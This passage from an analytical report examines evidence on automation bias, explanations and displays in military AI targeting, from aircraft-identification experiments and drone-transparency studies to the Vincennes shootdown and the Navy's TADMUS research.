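In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested a much larger group of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Horowitz was also the Pentagon official responsible for the directive.) Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. They practised on five pictures, then judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could switch to it. The instructions presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

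Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds when they could. When the adviser was an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

People were three to four percentage points more likely to switch their answers when the task was difficult. Describing an algorithm as extensively tested added nearly two points, even though it was wrong as often as the other algorithm. People who did well on the practice pictures switched less. Those who had judged every practice picture correctly changed 18% of their answers after advice from an algorithm, compared with more than 25% for those who had misjudged every one.

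These results show who takes advice, but not directly who takes bad advice, because switching an answer could correct a mistake as easily as cause one. Participants also did little better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct out of five pictures with no time limit, when guessing would average 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow an extensively tested algorithm.

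The upper end of the curve is also less certain than the rest. About three-quarters of respondents scored below 0.31 on an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The experiment gives some reason to worry about operators who have had a single lecture on AI, but weaker grounds for thinking that experts would be safe.

### When the operator knows more than the machine

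A human check should be most valuable when the person has information the machine lacks. An older experiment set up this situation. In the early 2000s, the US Navy was developing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, with up to 128 missiles in a single strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering undergraduates a printed chart of missiles and targets and asked them which missile to send to a newly discovered target.

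Each student solved one problem with a computer's ranking of three suitable missiles and another without it. For half the students, the briefing included intelligence that the software couldn't take into account and that made its recommendation wrong. The correct response was to use the intelligence and ignore the ranking.

The ranking made the students significantly faster but had no significant effect on their overall accuracy (p = 0.22). Among students who had the ranking, those who got a wrong recommendation chose the right missile significantly less often than those who got a correct one (p = 0.024). Some students didn't overrule the computer even though they had the information they needed to do so.

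The problems with extra intelligence may have been harder, so the computer's advice may not explain the whole difference. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test doesn't establish cause and effect, but they thought the risk serious enough to change the design. In their next prototype, the computer would do the tedious calculation of which missiles could reach the target, and the operator would choose among them without a ranking from the computer.

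The gain in speed could lead to more wrong attacks. If a tool lets a crew handle twice as many targets without catching a larger share of the errors, the number of wrong attacks doubles. A designer who looked only at decision times would still count the ranking as a success.

### From students to soldiers

Even trained people seem vulnerable to bad advice. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who received advice from a computer did better than unaided pilots when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong.

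Training may still help people reject wrong advice from an algorithm. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed the easier pictures, in which participants could see enough to check the answer. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimate that cadets switched to a wrong answer in 8.3% of the cases in which an algorithm gave wrong advice, compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

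Kahn and colleagues tentatively credit the cadets' military education, which includes lessons on AI. That may be right, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove this advantage. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot, and many lived in other countries.

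The cadets had only two possible answers, so whenever a cadet's first answer was wrong, wrong advice agreed with it. A cadet who kept that answer had not caught the error, but was not counted as having followed bad advice. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the cadets' catch rate was about 92%.

The paper's figures for rejecting correct advice, 44.4% of cases for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, have a similar problem. The counts suggest that these figures are not values of r, so they don't show that a human check would throw away almost half of all correct proposals. The 236 cadets each judged five easier pictures and received an algorithm's advice on about 44% of them, which makes about 520 cases. The published percentage is based on 516 cases, so it appears to include those in which the cadet was already right and the algorithm agreed. These cadets had no reason to switch, yet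 they seem to count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues concede that people may keep their answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the algorithm. They also suggest that training can reduce one kind of mistake without affecting the other, which is plausible, but these percentages do little to support it.

The study closest to real targeting found something different. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, used a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system from military targeting. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment, despite widespread fears of automation bias.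 The aversion was strongest when the expected collateral damage was high, and explanations reduced it.

This result does not necessarily contradict Holbrook's. Students who can hardly remember a picture may follow a machine, while soldiers who expect an attack to kill bystanders may resist the machine. Holbrook's participants were also more reluctant to change a target from "civilian" to "enemy". If soldiers behave the same way in war, their checks will be strictest where a wrong attack would do the most harm, and the simple formula will understate the benefit.

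But aversion does not necessarily make a person better at telling wrong attacks from right ones. A person who grows more suspicious of every proposal raises both d and r, and moves towards the operator in the table who rejects everything. Rejecting a target in an experiment also cannot lose a battle. The same soldiers might approve proposals that they turned down in the study if a commander were pressing them for more strikes.

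Surveys of senior officers can't establish how often a human check stops a wrong attack, because an officer's stated trust in AI doesn't show whether they would notice a mislabelled jet. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, varying the features of scenarios to learn what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions.

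The patterns in the student and public samples probably apply to soldiers better than the percentages do. Soldiers, too, probably rely more on a machine when they are unsure, when the task is hard and when they think the machine is competent. The time limits may suit some jobs better than others. Seven seconds is plausible for air defence, but reviewers of planned strikes may have longer, and Kahn and colleagues doubt early reports that Israeli reviewers had only seconds for each target in Gaza.

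The advice in these experiments also differed from what a current AI model would give a crew. Holbrook's robot gave random answers, and the aircraft tests assigned right and wrong recommendations at random. A fielded system should be wrong much less often, but Kahn and colleagues note that today's AI tends to make plausible mistakes, which are harder to spot. They also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

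A more accurate machine can still make people safer, even if the operator relaxes and catches a smaller share of its mistakes. If the share of wrong proposals in the invented example fell from 10% to 2%, and the catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, 16 wrong attacks would go ahead instead of 40. The improvement would come from the machine's accuracy, since the human check would be less effective than before.

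Rare mistakes also make the catch rate hard to measure. Testers need roughly 100 wrong proposals to estimate a catch rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, crews would have to review about 10,000 proposals to see that many. Testers can save time by planting extra mistakes, but a crew that sees a mistake every few minutes will probably be more alert than one that hasn't seen any for a month.

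## Do explanations help operators notice the machine's mistakes?

Explanations usually help people use a machine's advice better, mainly by leading them to accept more of its correct advice. Most of the evidence does not show that explanations help people catch more of the machine's mistakes, and in some experiments people caught fewer with them. An explanation that only makes operators more willing to accept correct proposals does not change the number of wrong attacks.

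### What the operator might see

Suppose a drone photographs a long vehicle parked under trees, and its software labels the vehicle a missile launcher. The operator must decide whether to allow an attack. Designers could give the operator several kinds of information, and each would expose different mistakes.

| Information | Example | A mistake it could expose | A mistake it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
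| Current state and plan | "Vehicle 17 selected; attack in 40 seconds unless stopped" | The operator thought the drone would wait for approval | The vehicle is a timber lorry |
| Confidence | "Missile launcher, 87%" | A doubtful label, if the percentage is low | A confident but wrong label |
| Evidence for this label | The photograph, with a long cylinder on the vehicle highlighted | The cylinder is plainly a log | A family is sheltering just outside the photograph |
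| Record for investigators | The image, time, label, software version and operator's response | The software has mislabelled other timber lorries | Any mistake, until the attack is over |

Puscas asks whether 87% would be enough to attack, and what the other 13% means. Whether it is enough depends on what is at stake. If a wrong attack does k times as much harm as stopping a correct one, and the label is right with probability p, the expected harm is (1 − p) × k from attacking and p from holding back. Attacking does less harm only if

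p > k / (1 + k).

If the probability that the target is a real launcher is 87%, attacking does less expected harm than holding fire only if a wrong attack would be less than about 6.7 times as harmful as sparing a real launcher. If it would be ten times as harmful, the probability has to exceed 91%. Meeting this threshold is not enough to make an attack lawful, because attackers must still do everything feasible to verify the target.

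The sum also works only if labels with a score of 87% are right about 87% of the time. In *Trusting AI*, a 2023 monograph for the US Army, Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues propose giving each system a "model card", a short summary of its purpose, limits and test results. Their sample card describes software that finds tracked vehicles in satellite images. The card translates calibrated scores into words, so 87% becomes "very likely", and the software gives no label below 45%. But according to the card, nobody trained the software to tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones. It could correctly label a vehicle "main battle tank" with 95% confidence when the tank belongs to its own side.

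### How software explains a label

Software can find out which part of a photograph led to a label by changing parts of the image and measuring how the score changes. If the launcher score drops from 87% to 30% when the software covers the cylinder, the cylinder mattered, and the screen can highlight it. LIME, a popular method, does roughly this for a single case and lists how much each feature contributed. Puscas notes that LIME is sometimes unreliable.

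A highlight shows which pixels raised the score, but not why. If a log is on the vehicle where a missile tube could be, an operator who has just read "missile launcher" may look at the highlighted log and see a tube.

Software can also show similar past cases. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers and finds the stored photographs whose numbers are closest. The operator might then see three confirmed launchers parked under trees, which looks like strong evidence even though the resemblance may come from the trees. If the archive has no photographs of timber lorries, the closest match to a timber lorry may well be a launcher.

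A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change that would have produced a different label. For example, the screen might show that the label would have been "lorry" without the cylinder. The operator then at least knows which detail to check.

Generated text is the easiest kind of explanation to read. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat system that explains alerts about suspected cyber-attacks on drones. A language model turns the user's question into a request to other explanation tools and summarises their results in prose. A separate program has already classified the alert, so the language model plays no part in the decision it explains. Its prose can be clear and confident even when the evidence is weak.

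An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the output. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by deletion. They took the k features that the explanation ranked highest, replaced them with other realistic values, and measured the fall in the probability of the original label:

Δ(k) = original probability − average probability after replacement.

They averaged the result for k from 1 to 5. If the highlight on the vehicle is faithful, replacing the cylinder should lower the launcher score much more than replacing a random patch of forest.

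However, the deletion test cannot show whether the label is correct. If the software mistook a log for a missile tube, a perfectly faithful explanation would highlight the log. The operator would still have to recognise it as a log, and may not be able to if the photograph is blurred.

### Drone operators accept more good advice

In the studies closest to this problem, people are in charge of unmanned vehicles, and researchers vary how much a software adviser reveals, which they call "agent transparency". In a common scheme, the lowest level of transparency shows the adviser's goals, the next adds its reasoning and the highest adds the results it predicts.

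In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of vehicles with help from an adviser, which recommended a preferred plan and an alternative for each mission. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the adviser was wrong in three of every eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Participants performed better and trusted the adviser more as transparency rose, without taking longer or having a higher workload. Seeing the adviser's reasoning may have helped them notice what it had left out.

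*Mercado's* result is encouraging, but a later experiment on the same kind of task looked separately at how people responded to correct and wrong advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, and in each mission they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles. The automated adviser was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display showed only how the adviser weighted travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. In the other half, it also showed the adviser's calculations and predictions.

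When the adviser was wrong, the fuller display contained the error, such as a missing rain symbol or an incorrect figure. Yet the students rejected no more of the wrong recommendations than before. They did accept more of the correct ones, reached correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. In the earlier formula, r fell while d stayed the same. If r fell from 10% to 5% for the careful operator in the invented example, 45 correct attacks would be lost instead of 90, but 40 wrong attacks would still go ahead.

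The students could not reject every recommendation that contained an error, because the adviser also made harmless errors in a tenth of the missions it got right. They had to find an error and work out whether it changed the answer. Operators of real weapons would face the same difficulty, since a system that highlights an irrelevant tree may still be right that the vehicle is a launcher.

Other experiments cited in the same paper suggest that the effect of fuller displays depends on the machine's reliability. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) found that fuller displays helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable adviser, but not from a highly reliable one. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that people with a fuller display caught fewer mistakes. Tests with experts in more realistic settings, such as nuclear plant control and soldiers' manoeuvres, have generally found that transparency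 improves performance. But performance can improve because experts accept more good advice, as the students did, even if they don't catch more mistakes.

### Persuasive explanations

Nguyen and colleagues give a clearer warning. They divided 57 people with experience of AI equally into three groups. One group saw only the software's verdicts on possible cyber-attacks, another also had a dashboard of explanations, and the third could question the chat system. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, and the software was right about 14 of them. Participants gave one answer before using the interface and another afterwards.

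| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Final answers that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Wrong first answers that participants corrected when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Correct first answers that participants kept when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate overall, but the chat users scored hardly better than the 70% they would have got by accepting every verdict. Those who had the right answer and were then shown a wrong verdict nearly always gave up their answer. If operators behaved this way with the vehicle under the trees, most of those who had recognised a timber lorry would change their minds after a fluent but wrong explanation.

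The exact percentages deserve little weight because each person saw only six wrong verdicts, and the last row counts only those for which the person's first answer was right. The reported statistical significance of the fall also seems too strong for 57 people whose results varied this widely, perhaps because the analysis treated several results from each person as independent. Participants were auditing alerts after the event, not deciding whether to attack. Still, the direction of the change agrees with older findings.

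In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no significant further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

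Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Explanations made no significant difference to this gap. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits Mercado's experiment, in which people could improve on the adviser because they had outside information.

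These experiments mostly used much weaker AI than operators might have now, and Nguyen's chat system used Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. Newer models could give more accurate explanations, but they also write more persuasively. Researchers would have to test which effect is stronger.

Explanations may influence people most when they already agree with the machine. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), 263 civilians with no medical training made triage decisions in simulated emergencies. They trusted the AI more when its choice matched theirs, and explanations increased trust most in those cases. Participants who received no explanations trusted the AI less, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Smith and colleagues measured trust, not errors caught, but their result suggests that an operator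 who has also mistaken the timber lorry for a launcher might become surer of it after reading an explanation.

Recent military studies don't settle whether explanations help operators notice the machine's mistakes. In the Israeli targeting experiments, explanations reduced soldiers' aversion to algorithmic advice. Whether that helps or causes harm depends on whether the targets they had been rejecting were correct. JED's *Speed Alone Won't Bridge the AI Trust Gap* (2025) reports more promising results for RELAX, a program for explaining military AI. Its developers tested users in situations where AI agents performed well and where they performed badly, and found that explanations helped people understand when to rely on the agents. Independent tests would be more convincing, especially if they counted how many wrong target proposals people stopped.

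### Making people check

If people use explanations as a reason to agree, designers can try to make them think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants chose ingredients to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, others had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with simply showing the AI's answer and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

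Operators who decide first may still defer to the machine, however. Many participants in Nguyen's study and in Holbrook's simulated drone strikes abandoned the answer they had already given. Operators might give their first answer more weight if they also had to record their reasons. At the drone console, the screen could hide the software's label until the operator had noted what the vehicle looked like and what was near it. The operator would then have specific observations to compare with the explanation.

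Showing the machine's confidence has had mixed results. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, about half the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, meaning it was right 90% or 60% of the time. When it was less confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, so they gained nothing overall. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), whose experiment the same paper describes, found that pilots who saw a system's current confidence were less likely to follow bad advice about ice on their aircraft. But that system was right in only 25% of low-confidence cases, and many pilots rejected its advice whenever confidence was low, even when it was right.

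A confidence label helps most when it separates cases that call for different decisions. Advice that is 60% likely to be right is usually worth following if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With k = 5, the threshold for attacking is 83%, so an operator should hold back at 60% but might proceed at 90%. The students' result therefore doesn't show that confidence labels would be useless in targeting.

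Letting operators choose how much they see does not seem to solve the problem either. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a 2025 study by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that greater transparency made people more accurate, but people who could choose the level did no better than those with a fixed setting.

### Pfaff, Deveraux and the commander's decision

Pfaff's view that explainability probably matters more than accuracy in targeting is hard to defend if it is about how well operators catch the machine's mistakes. The careful operator in the invented example lets 40 wrong attacks through. Halving the machine's error rate would reduce that to 20. Explanations would have to raise the operator's catch rate from 60% to 80% to achieve the same reduction, and the fuller display in the 2024 experiment didn't raise the catch rate at all.

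His argument works better for commanders, who decide where and how to use a system. Pfaff and colleagues point out that an accuracy figure can mislead. In a set of 90 tanks and 10 self-propelled guns, software that labels every vehicle a tank is 90% accurate, and so is software that correctly identifies 80 of the tanks and all 10 guns. A commander looking for guns needs to know which kind of software they have. Likewise, software trained only on tanks in the desert is likely to make mistakes when snow partly covers a tank.

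The commander would learn of such limits from the model card. The sample card includes warnings against using images coarser than 75 centimetres in resolution or taken at too great an angle from the vertical. A commander who knew this could order another photograph of the supposed launcher, or forbid attacks that depend on a poor one. But these warnings come from tests and training records, not from an explanation of why the software labelled one vehicle a launcher. So Pfaff's reason for valuing explainability, that it lets commanders adjust controls as conditions change, is mostly a reason for good documentation.

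Deveraux also sees some value in explanations. He thinks the Pentagon's requirement probably serves to build trust in autonomous weapons as the armed forces gradually introduce them. He doubts that every weapon can meet it, so he expects exceptions.

Pfaff and colleagues concede that even the scientists who build neural networks often cannot tell which inputs produced an output. They disagree with Deveraux about what to do with an accurate weapon that nobody can explain. Pfaff's position implies that commanders should trust it less and supervise it more closely. Deveraux would let a trained staff use it within a carefully planned mission and examine the results later.

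If explanations rarely help operators catch mistakes, Deveraux's exceptions would sacrifice less than they seem to. But they would make it more important to know the weapon's limits, since audits cannot prevent the first wrong attack. An exception would be easier to defend if testers had measured the weapon's error rate in the terrain, weather and traffic of the planned mission.

Pfaff (2026) has since changed his emphasis, arguing in *From Reliability to Fit* that armed forces should shift their focus from the model's reliability to "cognitive fit" within teams of people and machines. Good teamwork may help people interpret a doubtful label, but they still need information that the machine lacks or has misread.

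### When seconds count

Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, list six dimensions of human control over AI, including enough time to decide and enough understanding of the system's reasoning. At the air-defence battery, reading an explanation takes time away from the decision. An operator who spends eight of the twelve seconds reading has four left to check the explanation and stop the launch. Puscas also warns that explanations may increase operators' workload in intense combat.

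The students in the 2024 experiment decided faster with explanations, so explanations need not slow people down. But the students had practised a single repetitive task and were not under attack. At the battery, a short line such as "no transponder reply; friendly flight due on this bearing" would probably help more than a paragraph, because it gives the operator a reason to doubt the label. This would work only if the display used the flight schedule as well as the radar.

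For Pfaff's approach to work at this speed, most of the explaining has to happen before the alert. Crews and commanders would learn, for example, that the software does badly with broken transponders. Pfaff and colleagues also suggest a controller that decides when a person must intervene, based on the commander's tolerance for risk, the software's confidence, the choice of weapon and the likelihood of collateral damage or friendly fire. When the software was not highly confident, the attack would wait for a person to verify the label. This would reserve people's attention for doubtful cases, but mistakes made with high confidence could still get through. A real missile may also land while the battery waits.

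Deveraux's approach would accept that the crew can't get a useful explanation on screen in the last few seconds, and would rely instead on limits set beforehand and an investigation afterwards. Boardman and McNeish similarly note that prior or indirect control may be the only option when a weapon has to respond too quickly for live supervision.

The staff considering the supposed launcher may have several minutes. They can use a highlight or a counterfactual to choose a detail to check, then look for it in a photograph from another angle. Rereading the explanation of the first photograph gives them no independent evidence.

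### What a record can do afterwards

Under the sample model card, the software gives every detected object a unique number, which stays with the object throughout the targeting process. It also records the object's location, the time, the label, the confidence and whether an analyst approved it. Investigators could use these records to find other attacks that relied on the same version of the software. Engineers could add timber lorries to the training data, and instructors could show operators the photographs that others had misread.

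To explain the mistake, investigators would also need the original input and the exact software version. If engineers have updated the model since the attack, it may now label the vehicle differently or highlight a different part of it. The record should also preserve what the operator saw on the screen, since the engineers' later explanation may be much clearer.

But a complete record of the decision doesn't show what the vehicle was. Someone has to find that out from the site, later images or witnesses. If nobody does, a mistaken attack on a timber lorry may remain in the database as a destroyed missile launcher, and engineers may use it as a training example.

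Records of operators' decisions can also be falsely reassuring. Pfaff and colleagues suggest checking whether analysts overturn roughly 20% of the labels that have 80% confidence. If they don't, something may be wrong. But suppose 20 of every 100 such labels are wrong, and analysts catch 60% of the wrong ones and reject 10% of the correct ones. They overturn 12 wrong labels and 8 correct ones, 20 in total, so the system passes the check even though 8 wrong labels got through. Testers can discover this only if they know the true identity of at least some of the vehicles.

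Finally, records may shift blame onto operators. Puscas warns that if AI were fully transparent and explainable, people might hold the operator entirely responsible for an error. An investigator who sees that the screen highlighted a log may conclude that the operator should have noticed it. The investigator should first find out how many other trained operators notice the log when they see the same screen for the same length of time.

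## Do better displays and training reduce mistakes by weapon crews?

In a simulator, better displays helped experienced naval officers spot important aircraft sooner and defend their ships in time. The US Navy's reports on those experiments don't show that crews attacked fewer wrong targets, either in the simulator or at sea. The Navy began the research after one of its crews shot down an airliner, which makes it an unusually relevant test of human-centric design for weapon crews.

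### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The cruiser's radar picked it up 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

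The ship's Aegis air-defence system collected data for the crew but didn't choose the target. The captain decided to fire and turned the firing key.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had the ship's computer recordings, so they could compare the system's data with what the crew reported at the time and remembered afterwards.

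| | Recorded data | What crew members reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A civilian transponder code for the whole flight | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, reaching 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending; several remembered about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside an air corridor 20 nautical miles wide, 3.4 miles from its centre line | Off the usual airliner route and manoeuvring to attack |

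The mistaken identity came partly from the equipment. The identification supervisor read transponder codes with a device that received signals from one area at a time and didn't follow an aircraft as it moved. The supervisor left the device aimed at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off, and Fogarty concluded that it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The ship's main computer never linked the military code to the airliner, but the supervisor reported a possible F-14 over the internal radio circuit, and another crew member added the label "F-14" to the large screens.

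Those screens showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but they couldn't show its altitude in real time. Officers had to read the altitude from a small block of text on their own consoles. The screen in front of the captain's air-defence adviser also drew the airliner's corridor as a single line, without showing that it was 20 miles wide.

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, who kept senior officers informed, began to report that it was descending. The adviser passed this on to the captain without checking the nearest console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser later testified to having no reason to doubt colleagues who had been reliable before. The captain was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and relied on the adviser.

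Not everyone accepted the label. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. About 18 miles away, crew members on the frigate USS Sides identified the aircraft as a civilian flight, and their captain judged it was no threat. But the Sides was not in the gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

### What the inquiry blamed

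Fogarty found no negligence by the crew and recommended no punishment. He partly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. He also pointed to stress and lack of time. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Meanwhile, the ship was turning sharply at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment were falling off the desks.

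Navy medical specialists suggested that the coordinator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the belief that an F-14 was attacking. They called this "scenario fulfillment". The explanation is plausible, but the specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed.

Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have read out distances that others took for altitudes, or may have mixed up the two numbers on the console. The numbers were easy to confuse because the aircraft was at about 12,400 feet when it was 12 miles away. After that the distance fell while the altitude rose, so anyone who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" might have thought the aircraft was diving. If this happened, a clearer display would help more than training people to cope with stress.

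The crew's memories are not enough to settle the question. Several people clearly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but Fogarty traced one of those memories to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreckage was falling.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who ordered the inquiry, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He also thought that without the F-14 label, the crew would probably have kept treating the aircraft as an unidentified threat. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe said the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out an attack.

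Crowe is right that a display can't change a rule that treats an unidentified aircraft as hostile until someone proves otherwise. But he seems to underrate the combined effect of several mistakes that all made the aircraft seem hostile. A civilian code and a steady climb would have been good reasons to wait. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

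A fully automatic Aegis might well have fired on the airliner too if it had been set to attack any unidentified aircraft that approached from a military airfield and ignored warnings. Crowe noted that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft.

The most important mistakes here came from people who had correct data available, so automation bias was not the main problem. The catch rate would not include this kind of error, because Aegis had not proposed the attack.

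The crew had also been trained. The Navy had given the ship its highest readiness ratings, and the crew had practised telling attackers from other air traffic during an exercise in the Philippines. But the ship missed two exercises designed for the Middle East because it left early, and the officer formally in charge of coordinating air defence had not completed the qualification for that post. The certification that Deveraux proposes might have caught the missing qualification, but most of the others who made mistakes were already qualified.

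The crew also had reason to expect an enemy. In the month before the attack, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times, including Iranian military aircraft 125 times and airliners only twice. Fogarty recommended exercises in which some target drones fly like airliners, so that crews would practise holding fire as well as shooting. He also wanted the large screens to be able to show altitude and the transponder device to follow the selected aircraft.

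### The Navy's new display

The Navy then set up a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Johnston and Paris, who worked on its training methods, trace it to the Vincennes and USS Stark incidents. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship did not fire back. The Navy therefore wanted crews to defend themselves in time without attacking the wrong aircraft.

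*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the programme's research on officers' decisions. When officers assessed a situation, 87% of their exchanges of information involved matching what they saw to something familiar, and only 12% involved building a new explanation. They nearly always chose their response from a set of planned tactics.

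In simulators, experienced officers made some of the same mistakes that the crew of the Vincennes made about Flight 655. They remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and connected events with the wrong aircraft. Some kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later.

The researchers decided against a machine that would make the decision. They wanted to present existing data in a form that officers could absorb quickly, and their prototype had several parts:

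- A graph showed an aircraft's altitude and distance over time, along with the reach of its weapons and the ship's.
- A timeline showed which actions the crew had planned and which they had already taken.
- Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions behind it.

On such a display, Flight 655 would have appeared as a line climbing towards the ship. The panel might have listed the civilian code and the climb as evidence against an attack. But a better display doesn't correct bad data, so the panel might also have listed the mistaken military code as evidence for an attack.

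Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the display with eight expert teams, focusing on the captain and the tactical action officer. Each team completed four simulated peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft. They used only the existing equipment in two missions and added the new display in the other two. Varying the order reduced the risk that practice would explain the results.

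At set points, the researchers asked the officers which aircraft mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Officers with the new display identified significantly more of the critical aircraft early and midway through the missions (p < 0.05), but the difference was not significant late in the missions, when the threats may have become obvious anyway. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats (p < 0.05).

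Crews using the new display talked less, mainly because they had less need to ask one another for sensor data. They asked fewer questions about altitude, speed and electronic signals, but still had to ask where an aircraft was on the map, which wasn't connected to the display. The officers liked the display and rated its usefulness 5.97 out of 7.

These results are encouraging for situation awareness, but the researchers do not report how often crews attacked friendly or neutral aircraft, which is the mistake that led to the research. Officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding such attacks, but that is an opinion. The researchers had also predicted that better-informed officers would delay provocative actions, such as aiming a fire-control radar at an aircraft. They found no difference in how many aircraft the crews warned or targeted with radar. Some of their experts then argued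 that these actions might be a poor measure of performance. That may be true, but the study still provides no objective evidence that the display made crews more restrained.

The experiment also couldn't show which part of the display helped. A crew might benefit from the altitude graph and ignore the list of evidence, or do better just because it had an extra screen. *Air Threat Assessment*, a later review of the Navy's studies by Liebhaber and Feher, develops a model of how officers judge threats and uses it to propose guidelines for displays.

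### Training the whole team

A new display for the captain can't correct every mistake other people make over the radio, so the programme also trained teams to share information, question assumptions and work under stress. Johnston and Paris report that several methods improved performance in experiments, including exposure to stress, critical-thinking lessons and training for team leaders.

In 1999, the Navy was testing training and the new display together. Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* describes a plan to compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. The participants were experienced officers at the Surface Warfare Officers School. Each team included a captain, an air-defence coordinator, an identification supervisor and a tactical information coordinator, all posts that had mattered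 on the Vincennes.

The trained teams spent two and a half hours on computer lessons about decisions and half an hour on teamwork. They then practised in the simulator for another two and a half hours. After each practice mission, they replayed it on the new display and discussed what they had done well or badly. The replay showed everyone what the captain could see, and therefore what they still needed to tell the captain.

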